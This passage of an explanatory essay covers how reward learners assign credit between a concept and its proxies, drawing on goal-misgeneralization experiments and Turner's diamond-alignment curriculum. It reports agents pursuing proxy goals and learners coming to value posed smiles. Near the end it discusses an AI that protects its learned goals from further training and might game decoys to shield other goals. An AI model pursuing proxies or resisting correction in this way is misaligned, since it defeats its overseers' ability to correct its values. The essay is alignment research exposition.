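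Byrnes says he doesn't know the imprinting research well enough to be sure of this sketch, and the permanent stop looks too strict. McCabe describes chicks that had imprinted on a green or blue ball and switched to the other color after long exposure to it. In later experiments, the first preference tended to return after a few days. *The power of innate* (2022) notes, however, that a preference for a natural-looking object is difficult to reverse by exposing chicks to a less natural one.

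If a value function worked the same way, a designer could partly correct an early attachment to the wrong concept, but would need to check later that the old preference hadn't come back.

### Learning to recognize hands from things that move

Imprinting teaches an animal what a single object looks like. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, tested whether an equally simple signal could teach a computer model a whole category. Infants learn to recognize hands early, even though this is surprisingly difficult because hands are small, constantly change shape and rarely stand out from the background.

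The researchers gave their model a built-in detector for "mover events", in which something moves into contact with a stationary object and changes it. The detector divides the video into small squares and looks for a square that is still for two seconds, has motion flow in and out within a second, and then is still again but looks different. It has no concept of a hand or even of an object, but in ordinary videos of people, it is usually a hand that picks up a cup or puts it down.

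About 65 percent of the image patches that the detector selected contained hands, compared with 17 percent of patches selected by motion alone. The figure was less than 2 percent for patches selected by visual salience, by a general-purpose object detector, or by how characteristic they were of images of people.

The model treated all mover patches as examples of hands and trained a classifier on them. At first the classifier found only 2 percent of the hands in new videos, mostly hands grasping things, but 97 percent of its detections were correct. The model then tracked each detected hand for up to two seconds, which gave it more examples of the same hand in other shapes. It also learned where hands usually are in relation to the face and arms. After three rounds, it performed almost as well as a version trained on manually labelled images.

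The model also learned from mover events to tell where people were looking, since people tend to look at an object as they take hold of it. Each time the detector fired, the model paired an image of the person's face with the direction from the face to the event. It could then estimate the gaze direction of people it had never seen almost as accurately as human observers could. Besides the mover detector, the researchers built in a face detector and a method for using nearby body parts to find hands.

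The first classifier was almost always right even though a third of its training examples were wrong, presumably because hands resemble one another and the mistakes had little in common for it to learn. Scattered errors in a built-in signal may therefore do little harm, but consistent errors are a problem because a classifier can learn them. Ullman and colleagues predict, for example, that if monkeys grew up watching an artificial device move objects, the parts of their brains that represent hands might come to represent the device as well.

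The model only learned to recognize hands, so it is evidence about the world-model rather than the value function. But the same reasoning suggests that a crude reward, such as a smile detector, might teach a learner to value happiness in a home where people smile mainly when they are happy. In a shop where tired staff smile at every customer, the detector's errors would be consistent, and the learner could come to value polite smiles instead.

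### What a designer could copy

The restriction on inputs is the simplest thing to copy. In the earlier example, "smile" ended up with 0.8 of the value and "happiness" with 0.2 because "smile" was four times as salient. If the value function had no connection to "smile", the same rewards would raise the value of "happiness" to 1.

A designer could also give the machine a separate value function for each drive, as Byrnes proposes. Fruit flies provide some biological precedent. According to the Asterisk essay on his work, they have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each of which signals to its own compartment of a learning center in the brain.

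However, separate value functions do not improve credit assignment by themselves. Suppose a household robot gets a reward of 1 for finishing a chore and another for a smile, and the two always arrive together. The active concepts are "chore done" (salience 0.4) and "happy person" (salience 0.1).

| Design | "Chore done" | "Happy person" |
|---|---|---|
| One value function for both rewards | 1.6 | 0.4 |
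| One for each reward, both connected to both concepts | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 |
| One for each reward, connected only to the matching concept | 1 | 1 |

Splitting the value function doesn't change which concepts can receive credit unless the designer also restricts the inputs. However, Byrnes notes that the split would let a designer see how much each drive contributes to a plan's appeal, even without understanding the plan, and immediately change how much each drive counts.

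A third possibility is to restrict when a value function learns. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes suggests that human compassion depends on something like this. Hard-wired circuits respond to faces, voices and touch, and they train a learned detector of other people. The detector learns only while those circuits indicate that someone is present, but it keeps working at other times. It can therefore respond to the thought of a stranger suffering far away, and the stranger's absence does not train it to stop. Songbirds also seem to switch some learning on and off. According to the Asterisk essay, their dopamine circuits signal errors when a bird practices alone but suppress those signals when it sings to a mate. Restricting learning in this way risks protecting bad values as well as good ones.

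Built-in limits work better for tastes than for happiness. Taste signals enter the brain along known nerves and reach a fairly predictable part of the cortex, so the genome can connect that part to a nausea predictor. The designer of a network with random initial weights likewise knows which inputs come from the camera and which from the microphone. But a learner has to form the concept of happiness by combining several kinds of input, such as people's faces, voices and letters, and nobody can say in advance which part of the network will come to represent it. Even in brains, the location of a concept depends partly on experience. For example, people born blind use much of their visual cortex for other purposes.

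The robot in the table had one value function connected only to "happy person", but a real designer would not know where to make that connection. The designer might connect the value function to a region that mostly represents people. That region would probably also contain "smiling person", "person who is pleased with me" and "person pretending to be happy", and all of them could compete for credit.

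The designer could instead wait until the learner has formed its concepts, search for "human flourishing" with tools for inspecting networks, and set that concept's value by hand. The designer would then have to stop or limit further learning in the value function, or later rewards could undo the change. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed a version of this plan in 2022, and Byrnes proposed a similar one in 2023. Byrnes has since become more pessimistic about it. One of his main worries is that the learner's understanding of the world will keep changing, and it may be unclear how a value attached to an old concept should apply to new ideas.

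## What trained networks learn when two features predict the same reward

Credit assignment is easier to test in artificial networks than in animals. An experimenter can give a hundred copies of a network the same rewards, then test each copy in a setting where two features that always appeared together during training now appear separately. Researchers did most of the basic experiments between 2020 and 2024, with networks that are tiny by today's standards. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found the same failures again and began to predict which feature a network would pursue.

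### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, so the reward function was exactly what the designers intended. But the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go to the end of the level" predicted the reward equally well.

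The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They sometimes picked up the coin on the way, so it is hard to judge how completely they ignored it. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean the trained agent was better at staying alive.

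In another game, agents guided a mouse through a maze to find cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers then moved the cheese, the agents still went to the corner. The researchers also tried training with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around that corner, so that the corner no longer predicted the reward perfectly. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

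Varied levels alone don't prevent this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents trained in the standard way on randomly generated grid worlds still pursued proxies, though choosing the training levels differently made this less common.

### Proxies that were useful in training

In CoinRun, reaching the end of the level earned no reward without the coin. Langosco and colleagues also built a game in which the proxy, collecting keys, did help the agent get the reward. Each key opened one chest, and only opening chests was rewarded. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in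 the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

Value had passed back to the key from the opened chest, just as it passed from the first bite to the cake box in Byrnes's example. But the agent hadn't learned that a key is worth something only while there is a chest left to open, because in training there was always a spare chest.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar game with apples, monsters and shields. An apple brought a reward of 1, a collision with a monster brought a reward of -1, and a shield destroyed one monster. Some agents trained on games of only 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always around. In games of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, though they had been rewarded for apples and never for shields. As a result, they ate fewer apples than agents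 that had trained on long games. They still pursued apples to some extent, and their behavior fell between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields when there are monsters", which is what we would expect if the two features had divided the credit.

In a third game, the agent had to visit colored spheres in a hidden order while a second character, an expert, visited them correctly. The agent learned to follow the expert. Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with a character that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this character and kept incurring penalties, even though its input included the reward it had just received.

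### Color, shape and luck

A network may use different features from the ones people notice. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, apparently because they had learned to seek the color rather than the shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a smaller version of the maze to find out why. Within each experiment they changed only the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on. Most of the first 100 agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as before. But when the line was green instead of red, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem.

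The explanation is that the network receives color as separate red, green and blue images, and yellow is a combination of red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by its red component, its green component or both. An agent that relies on green will treat a green line much like the yellow one it trained on. In tests with a red line and a green line on a black background, roughly as many agents preferred the red line as the green line. This preference accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how strongly agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so something else must also have affected their choices.

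A designer who asked only whether these agents valued "yellow" or "line" would have missed what many of them valued. The agents all had the same reward function but came to rely on different features, as the mice did in the experiment by Liebana and colleagues. The agents' differences came only from the random seed.

A few agents were very unusual. Of 512 trained on a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving through the maze competently. Testing one trained network may therefore be a poor guide to what the same procedure would produce next time.

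### Blocking in maze agents

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ran something close to Kamin's blocking experiment on 298 agents. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Most then trained with a different object. Afterwards, the researchers tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

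The agents' choices were consistent. The researchers gave each object a single score based on three quarters of an agent's choices, and these scores predicted the preferred object in 90 percent of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. Shape generally influenced the choices more than color did, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had seen. The cross was the strongest feature, and black, which was also the color of the walls, was the weakest. In an example of overshadowing, an agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects.

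Agents that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross showed blocking. Red already predicted the reward when the cross appeared, and these agents valued the cross shape much less, and red more, than agents that had trained only on the red cross.

Brown and Young took their model of this partly from the Rescorla-Wagner rule. It adds up the values of an object's features to get a total value v, and each training step changes the model's weights w in proportion to:

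(1 − τ·v) · p · (1 − p) · Sᵀφ

Here φ (phi) lists the features of the goal object, S contains the saliences, p is the probability that the agent goes for the object, and τ (tau) is a constant fitted to the data. All the features share the term 1 − τ·v, so they all stop learning when v reaches 1/τ, just as Rescorla-Wagner learning stops when the values add up to λ. The factor p·(1 − p) only makes learning slower when the agent almost always or almost never goes for the object.

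The fitted numbers show how large the effect is in the model. If all values start at zero, they come out as follows:

| Training | Final value of red | Final value of the cross shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 |

The total is 1.43 in both rows, so the two kinds of agent value a red cross equally. They would differ only when they met a blue cross or a red ring.

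The model correctly predicted the preferred object in 88 percent of cases. A version that used only the last stage of training was correct in 77 percent, so agents retain values from earlier stages. But a version that ignored the order of the stages was correct in 87 percent. Order can matter a lot when two goals share a feature, such as red here, but it explains little of the variation across all the agents. The study used one kind of network and one simple task, and it trained each agent with a single random seed.

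### Easy features against reliable ones

Researchers studying why a network learns one feature rather than the other can control the features more precisely in supervised learning, where the network learns from labelled examples instead of rewards. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on pictures in which two features, such as shape and color, both predicted the label perfectly. They then measured how well a linear decoder could recover each feature from the networks' internal activity.

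After training, one feature was always much easier to recover than the other. Color was easier to recover than shape, and shape was easier than texture. The decoder had found the same order in networks with random weights, so the feature that was easier to extract before training was also easier to recover afterward. Training sometimes made the other feature harder to recover than it had been at the start. The Rescorla-Wagner rule has no counterpart to this, because under that rule an overshadowed cue only gains less value.

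A network can rely more on an easy feature than on a hard one even when the easy feature is less predictive. In another of their experiments, a hard feature, which the network had to compute by combining several inputs, matched the label 90 percent of the time, but the network relied more on an easy feature that matched it 80 percent of the time.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it, from its predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label. They varied each separately. In one set of pictures, the colors of a circle and a square both predicted the label, and the network relied more on the larger object's color even when the smaller object's color was the better predictor. This bias increased with the depth of the network and was almost absent in linear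 networks.

This differs from cue competition under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which describes a linear learner. In the earlier example, "smile" gained four times as much value as "happiness" because it was more salient, but this was possible only because the two always occurred together. If they sometimes occur separately and "happiness" is the better predictor, the linear learner's values will approach the best linear prediction of the reward with enough training, and salience will affect only how long this takes. A network with a nonlinear hidden layer can keep favoring "smile". Hermann and colleagues prove a version of this for very wide two-layer networks, under some simplifying assumptions. If a value function is a deep network, a few unrewarded forced smiles may therefore correct it less than they would correct a linear learner.

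### How a quick feature starves a slow one

Another explanation is that learning one feature shrinks the error signal for learning the other. A network that sorts things into two classes usually learns by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the network's score in favor of the correct answer. The example's effect on the network's weights is scaled by 1/(1 + e^m). This factor falls from 0.5 when m is 0 and the network is undecided to about 0.007 when m is 5. So once a quickly learned feature has raised m to 5, a slower feature in the same example gets less than 2 percent of the original error signal.

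*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation", where the gradient is the direction and strength of the push. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues proved for a simplified network that strengthening one feature reduces the network's final response to another.

Blocking works in a similar way, since in both cases an early predictor reduces the error that drives learning about a later one. But the error in the Rescorla-Wagner rule corresponds to a squared loss, which behaves differently from cross-entropy. With a squared loss, a linear network learns independently about separate directions in the data, so features compete only if they overlap. "Smile" and "happiness" overlap completely if they always occur together. With cross-entropy, even learning about separate directions can interfere. Value functions usually learn with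 a squared loss because they predict a number rather than a class, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. Brown and Young nevertheless consider their agents' behavior consistent with gradient starvation.

Some recent language-model designs have an internal memory that the network corrects as it processes text. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) proves that one common form of this correction is identical to the Rescorla-Wagner rule, and derives formulas for how much blocking the rule produces.

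Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate starvation with colored pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a network to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with colors that agreed with the label 80 or 90 percent of the time. The network scored 91 percent in training but 24 percent on a test in which the colors were mostly reversed. This failure is less serious than it sounds, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. The digit's shape could predict the label only 75 percent of the time, so color was the better predictor in training.

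When the researchers added a penalty on large scores, the network got 68 percent on the same test. It had still learned about color, since it did as badly as before when shown color without digits, but it had now learned about shape too. Pezeshki and colleagues compare the problem to learning from a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Noticing the arrows does no harm, but if a network can find the best moves by following them, training doesn't push it to learn chess.

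Their experiment with photographs of celebrities is closer to the problem of smiles, because the data contained counterexamples. The network had to tell blond hair from dark hair, and very few of the blond people were men. It was right about 95 percent of pictures overall but only 40 percent of those of blond men, although it had trained on 1,387 pictures of them, just under 1 percent of the total. But in CoinRun, agents did much better when the coin was in a random place in just 2 percent of training levels, so the proportion of counterexamples needed varies by task.

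Easy features also dominate a network's internal activity when the features don't compete to predict the same output. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report two unrelated features through separate outputs, so that learning one did not reduce the error for the other. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for much more of the variation in their internal activity. Teaching the hard feature first reduced this difference but did not eliminate it. *Representation biases* (2025) suggests that part of the remaining difference arises because there are more ways to represent a complex feature.

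Neither feature lost anything in performance, so this isn't overshadowing. But this would complicate the plan to find the concept "human flourishing" inside a network and set its value by hand, because a designer might see a prominent "smile" and a faint "happiness" in a network that used both equally well.

### What the critic had learned

Most of the agent experiments measured behavior. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as getting low reward while acting as if pursuing some goal, though *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they don't define how low the reward must be. Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of the intended task. Its behavior must be consistent with another goal, but they say it need not represent that goal internally. An agent could meet either definition without having a value function.

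The CoinRun agents did have a value function. Their training method uses two connected networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic, which is the value function, helps train the actor, but the trained actor doesn't use it to choose actions.

Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also mapped which parts of the image affected the estimate most, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, although the maps do not rule out that the coin had some influence.

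They then changed the game so that the character could walk through the end wall. The critic gave its highest value to positions just before the wall, but the actor went straight through in all 114 trials where the character reached it. The designers had wanted the agent to get the coin, the critic had learned to value being next to the wall, and the actor had learned to go right. During training there was nothing beyond the wall, so all three goals led to the same behavior.

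In Byrnes's account of the brain, the value function evaluates plans while the learner is acting, so the critic is a better counterpart to it than the actor. The critic made the credit error directly by attaching value to the wall instead of the coin. However, this evidence comes from one critic in one game, and *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers have done relatively little to understand what such systems represent internally.

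The agent may have had no representation of the coin that could receive credit for the reward. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, wanted CoinRun agents to ask for help in unfamiliar situations. With methods that relied on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake, and further tests suggested that this state did not represent the coin. If so, the agent differed from a machine that has concepts of both smiles and happiness but values only smiles.

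### From these networks to a brain-like learner

A brain-like learner would probably have a concept of the coin, because its world-model would predict coins whether or not they helped to get reward. CoinRun may therefore overstate the risk that a learner lacks the intended concept. But "coin" and "end wall" would both be active when the reward arrived, and the learner would still have to divide the credit between them. *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) reports both blocking and overshadowing in a network whose design borrows from the cortex.

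Biological learners may not rely on the same features as artificial networks. Hermann and colleagues note that networks trained on ordinary photographs classify objects mainly by texture, while people classify them mainly by shape. Networks also differed, relying on color in some of these experiments and on shape in others. The general tendency to rely on whatever is easiest to extract is more likely to carry over. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) points to related problems in animal psychology, education and linguistics, and suggests that shortcut learning may be common to biological and artificial learners.

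In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that language models are a poor guide to brain-like systems because they get nearly all their abilities by imitation. A language model first learns to predict human text, and this directly makes it produce similar text. By contrast, a person who sees Ahmed queue and come away with ice cream learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but will want to queue only if they already want ice cream. A brain-like machine would likewise learn facts from watching people, while its desires would come from its reward function. The usual good behavior of language models would then be weak evidence of how such a machine would behave.

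He illustrates the point with numbers he admits are invented. A network with random weights might answer a hard mathematical problem correctly with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Learning to predict text, a form of imitation, raises this to 0.1 percent, a factor of 10⁴⁷. All the later training, including reinforcement learning, raises it to 30 percent, a factor of only 300.

One reply is that a factor of 300 can still matter a great deal for credit assignment. If a model already has two equally likely motives for the same answer, doubling the probability of one settles the choice. Later training could do that without creating any new ability, so experiments on how it strengthens one motive over another could still be informative about other learners. Byrnes also accepts that his description of language models may become false as developers use more reinforcement learning. He thinks we should worry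 more about language models in that case, and they would also be a better guide to the systems he has in mind.

His argument also doesn't apply to most of the evidence from games, because the CoinRun and maze agents learned from rewards without imitating anyone. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to have more in common with MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned board games and video games by reinforcement, than with language models. Unlike MuZero, the CoinRun and maze agents had no learned model to plan with, so we can't be sure that a planning system would make the same errors.

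Another difference is that researchers usually stopped training before the test, whereas a brain-like learner would keep learning. After running past a few coins and getting nothing, it might start to correct itself. Shah and colleagues tested a learner of this kind by rewarding it for cutting down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. While the agent was unskilled, cutting faster always earned more reward, so "cut as fast as possible" and "cut sustainably" fitted its rewards equally well. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In another version, no trees could grow back once the last one was gone. The agent cut them all down, and later learning could not reverse the loss.

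## Training environments and curricula that separate a concept from its proxies

When two concepts always occur together, the rewards are consistent with either one. An obvious remedy is decorrelation, or arranging training so that the intended concept and a proxy sometimes occur apart. The CoinRun agents did much better once a few training levels had the coin in an unusual place. But CoinRun had an accurate reward function, and with a crude one, decorrelation can make the problem worse.

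### A hundred smiles

Suppose a learner sees 100 smiles and predicts the reward after each by adding up the values of the concepts present. If every smile brings a reward of 1 and all 100 people are happy, any values for "smile" and "happiness" that add up to 1 will fit. If ten of the people are only posing and aren't happy, the only values that fit are 1 for "smile" and 0 for "happiness".

| Training | Value of "smile" | Value of "happiness" |
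|---|---|---|
| 100 genuine smiles, all rewarded | Anything, if the two add up to 1 | |
| 90 genuine and 10 posed smiles, all rewarded | 1 | 0 |
| 90 genuine smiles rewarded, 10 posed smiles not | 0 | 1 |

When someone poses a smile, "smile" is present without "happiness", so the value learned for "smile" has to match the reward on its own. If the reward comes from a smile detector, which fires on posed smiles too, these examples teach the learner to value smiles alone. Without them, it would probably have valued happiness at least a little. Happy people who don't smile have the same effect, because the detector never fires for them. Training on examples that separate a concept from its proxy helps only if the reward follows the intended concept more closely than it follows the proxy.

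Most detectors fire on some posed smiles but not all. If a detector fires on a share p of them, the best fit gives "smile" a value of p and "happiness" a value of 1 − p. For example, a detector that fires on 30% of posed smiles gives "smile" a value of 0.3 and "happiness" a value of 0.7.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule reaches these values only after long training. Suppose the saliences are still 0.4 for "smile" and 0.1 for "happiness", the learner starts with values of 0.8 and 0.2, the detector is accurate, and nine genuine smiles follow each posed one. The first posed smile is unrewarded and lowers "smile" from 0.8 to 0.48. Over the next nine genuine smiles, "smile" regains four fifths of the lost 0.32 and "happiness" gains the rest, which leaves "smile" at about 0.74. Each round of ten smiles therefore lowers the value of "smile" by 8 percent. After ten rounds the values are about 0.35 and 0.65,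 and it takes 53 rounds to bring "smile" below 0.01.

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes describes a case in which ordinary experience separates a concept from its proxy, with bad results. A hard-wired circuit can detect a big spider in view, but it can't detect a spider that the learner merely knows is nearby. The two situations have many concepts in common, so a learner that fears one will at first fear the other. But the hidden spider never triggers a penalty, so the learner eventually stops avoiding it. It could then feel better about a spider just by closing its eyes. People don't work this way, and Byrnes thinks this is because learned predictors feed into the brain's reward circuits, which extends the penalty to hidden spiders.

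### Adding more detectors

A designer might add detectors for voices and posture to the smile detector. How much this helps depends on how the reward function combines the three signals. If the reward is their average, and the training contains cases that separate them, a value function that fits the reward exactly assigns a third of the value to each of the proxies "smile", "cheerful voice" and "relaxed posture", and none to "happiness".

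Giving the reward only when all three detectors fire works better. No single signal then predicts the reward reliably, while happiness predicts it well, provided that few people can fake all three signals at once. If three of the ten posers can, a learner limited to "smile" and "happiness" will again settle on 0.3 for "smile" and 0.7 for "happiness". But if a learner's world-model also contains a concept like "looks and sounds happy", that concept can take all the credit with enough training, because it is present in every rewarded case and absent from every unrewarded one.

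This is still an improvement, since people seldom look and sound happy for long without being happy. But the three detectors' errors are probably correlated, because someone who can fake a smile can probably fake a cheerful voice too. If a tenth of posers fool each detector, only one in a thousand would fool all three if the errors were independent. Correlated errors would make that figure higher.

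A capable machine could also produce such cases itself, like the permanent smiles in Yudkowsky's essay. Byrnes argues in *The technical alignment problem* that any system able to find clever ways of meeting a specification will also find loopholes in it.

### Searching for the cases that matter

With an accurate reward function in CoinRun, it was enough for 2 percent of levels to separate the concept from its proxy, the smallest nonzero share Langosco and colleagues tried. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tests much smaller shares and explains why small shares can fail.

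Suppose a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese, which is in the corner of the maze in 99 percent of levels. If the best possible score in any level is at most 1, a mouse that always runs to the corner falls short of the best average by no more than 0.01. Training never reaches the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of it, the corner-running mouse counts as well trained. The proof shows only that training can produce such a mouse, because it doesn't account for which solutions are easiest for a network to learn.

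The paper's remedy is to train the agent on levels where it has high regret, which is the difference between the best possible score in a level and the agent's score. A second program, the adversary, searches for these levels. The corner-running mouse's regret is zero when the cheese is in the corner and high when it isn't, so the adversary keeps choosing levels with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to look for it. The researchers prove that an agent within some margin of the best possible result against a perfect adversary is also within that margin of the best score on any mixture of levels.

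The experiments used three kinds of maze: one where the cheese was usually in the corner, one where it was usually on a dish, and a version of the game with keys and chests. The share of levels that separated the goal from the proxy ranged from 0.001 percent to 10 percent. With levels chosen at random, agents pursued the proxy unless that share was at least about 10 percent in the corner maze and the key game, or about 1 percent in the dish maze. In the corner maze, all the adversarial methods succeeded at 1 percent, and some succeeded at lower shares.

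The best adversary could randomly edit levels as well as replay them, and the researchers gave it the exact best score for each level. It was robust at every nonzero share they tried. A real adversary would have to estimate the best score, for example from the agent's highest score so far. This estimate failed in the key game. Agents rarely scored well by luck in levels with few chests, so the adversary underestimated the regret there and did worse than random selection. When no training level separated the goal from the proxy, an adversary could help only if its edits could create one.

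The method also assumes that the reward is reliable in the unusual levels the adversary chooses. The researchers acknowledge that in practice a reward function may be wrong there. If the reward came from a smile detector, a learner that valued only happiness would ignore posed smiles and miss the rewards for them, so its measured regret would be highest where people were posing. The adversary would then choose more and more of those situations until the learner valued smiles.

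*Diversify and Disambiguate*, a 2022 paper by Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn, describes a method that requires less of the reward function. They trained a network with several outputs, all of which had to fit the labelled examples. The outputs also had to differ as much as possible on a separate set of unlabelled examples, in which the competing features no longer went together. They then used a few extra labels to identify the right output. If the method were applied to smiles, one output might score posed smiles highly and another might not, and a person could choose between them by judging a handful of photographs. The person needs to judge only a few cases, but has to be able to judge them. If every output has learned some version of "looks happy", the person's labels can't select one that has learned happiness.

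### A curriculum for valuing diamonds

Designers can also choose the order of training. The most detailed proposal of this kind is *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2022). It tells a story in which a fairly simple training procedure produces an AI whose goal is to make diamonds. Turner chose diamonds to avoid the question of what people value, and the story counts as a success even if the AI kills everyone. He presents the story as a template with invented details.

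Training begins without rewards. A large network learns to predict data that contain more about diamonds than usual, and then to imitate people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. After these two stages, the network should have a concept of diamonds that it can learn to value.

The trainers then put the AI in a robot body and reward it for approaching a diamond. At this stage the reward could reinforce "gem", "shiny object" or "object", so they replace the diamond with decoys and penalize the AI for approaching a sapphire, five chairs or a white shiny object that isn't a diamond. The trainers could also inspect the network and adjust the scenes until only its diamond feature separates the rewarded approaches from the penalized ones. Turner credits Charles Foster with the suggestion to put a label reading "diamond" under the diamond, so that the concept is more strongly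 active (more salient, in the language of conditioning). The trainers would need to put the label under some of the chairs as well, or the label could become a proxy.

Turner imagines between 50 and 1,000 of these trials. He wants to run them early, before the AI knows enough about its training to avoid decoys merely to protect some other goal.

Next, the trainers teach the AI to want more diamonds. They offer it a choice between two diamonds for certain and an even chance of five (2.5 on average), and reward it for taking the gamble. The tasks then get harder, from walking to a diamond to winning at chess and solving real mazes, and each one ends with a diamond and a reward. Turner expects the diamond concept to keep receiving the credit because it already explains the rewards, which would leave little credit for stranger concepts the AI forms later. Eventually the AI understands how training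 changes it and protects its interest in diamonds from further change.

### What the decoys miss

Turner's decoys separate diamonds from other objects, but they do not separate "a diamond exists" from "a diamond is near me". John Wentworth pointed out in the comments that an AI trained this way might want to be close to diamonds without ever thinking of making any, and might even dislike diamonds that are far away. He suggested rewarding the AI for increasing the total amount of diamond. Turner agreed that the trainers could add this, though he thought a strong desire to acquire diamonds would probably lead the AI to make them anyway. The trainers have to think of each proxy before they can decorrelate it from the concept.

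Wentworth was more worried about mistakes in the rewards. Turner had asked what would go wrong if a trainer rewarded the AI for 99 percent of cut gems but only 90 percent of uncut ones. Wentworth replied that missing a reward is harmless, but rewarding a convincing fake is dangerous because it strengthens "looks like a diamond" and weakens "diamond". The trainers can add fakes and penalize the AI for approaching them, but, as with the posed smiles, only fakes they can recognize. If they mistake a fifth of the fakes for diamonds, the best fit gives "looks like a diamond" a value of 0.2.

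Turner did not think a value of 0.2 was a serious problem, since many other rewards would come from video games and text adventures, where nothing looks like a real diamond. Quintin Pope, another researcher in the discussion, expected the AI to acquire many overlapping values, and perhaps to prefer polished diamonds to rough ones. Wentworth countered that a mixture of values would not necessarily produce mixed behavior. If most of the values are imperfect proxies, they are likely to fail in similar circumstances, and then some plan would satisfy nearly all of them without producing diamonds.

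How long training lasts probably matters. The maze agents that Brown and Young trained kept a mixture of values, which fits Pope's picture. But Byrnes argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that the longer a learner's desires keep updating, the more closely they match the reward function, including its errors. An AI might still value a mixture after 1,000 trials, but could come to value whatever its trainers actually reward if it kept learning for years.

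### Soares's objections

Nate Soares of MIRI replied to Turner in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022). A shard is Turner's term for a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations, such as a pull towards any diamond in sight. Soares doubts that the procedure would produce a general intelligence whose strongest shards concern diamonds. He argues that training only on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards them, and that if the trainers add tasks that require thinking, the new rewards will promote goals such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.

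Turner answers that his curriculum does include hard tasks, and that the AI can acquire other goals as long as diamonds remain the main one. His story depends on the diamond concept blocking other concepts from gaining value. We can check this with the earlier learning rules, although Turner's AI learns by strengthening rewarded actions instead of using a value function. Suppose "diamond" has a value of 1 and a reward of 1 arrives when the AI finishes a maze beside a diamond. The prediction error is 0, so "maze finished" gains no value. But blocking doesn't stop concepts that come before "diamond" from gaining value. If the AI starts the maze with no diamond in mind, its estimate jumps from 0 to 1 when the diamond comes into view, and "solving a maze" gains value just as opening the cake box did.

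If the AI is thinking about the diamond from the start, its value estimate is already 1, so "solving a maze" gains no value. Turner assumes that the AI will probably know a diamond is waiting. This is plausible for a short maze but less so for a chess game that takes all of the AI's attention. Soares's objection is therefore strongest for long, absorbing tasks, which are also the ones that would make the AI intelligent.

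Soares also expects the AI to value glittering things, stones cut in stylized ways, and being close to diamonds. Turner asks why the AI would value these "rather than" diamonds instead of valuing both. He accepts that the right value might not form, but regards this as a research question, not a fatal flaw.

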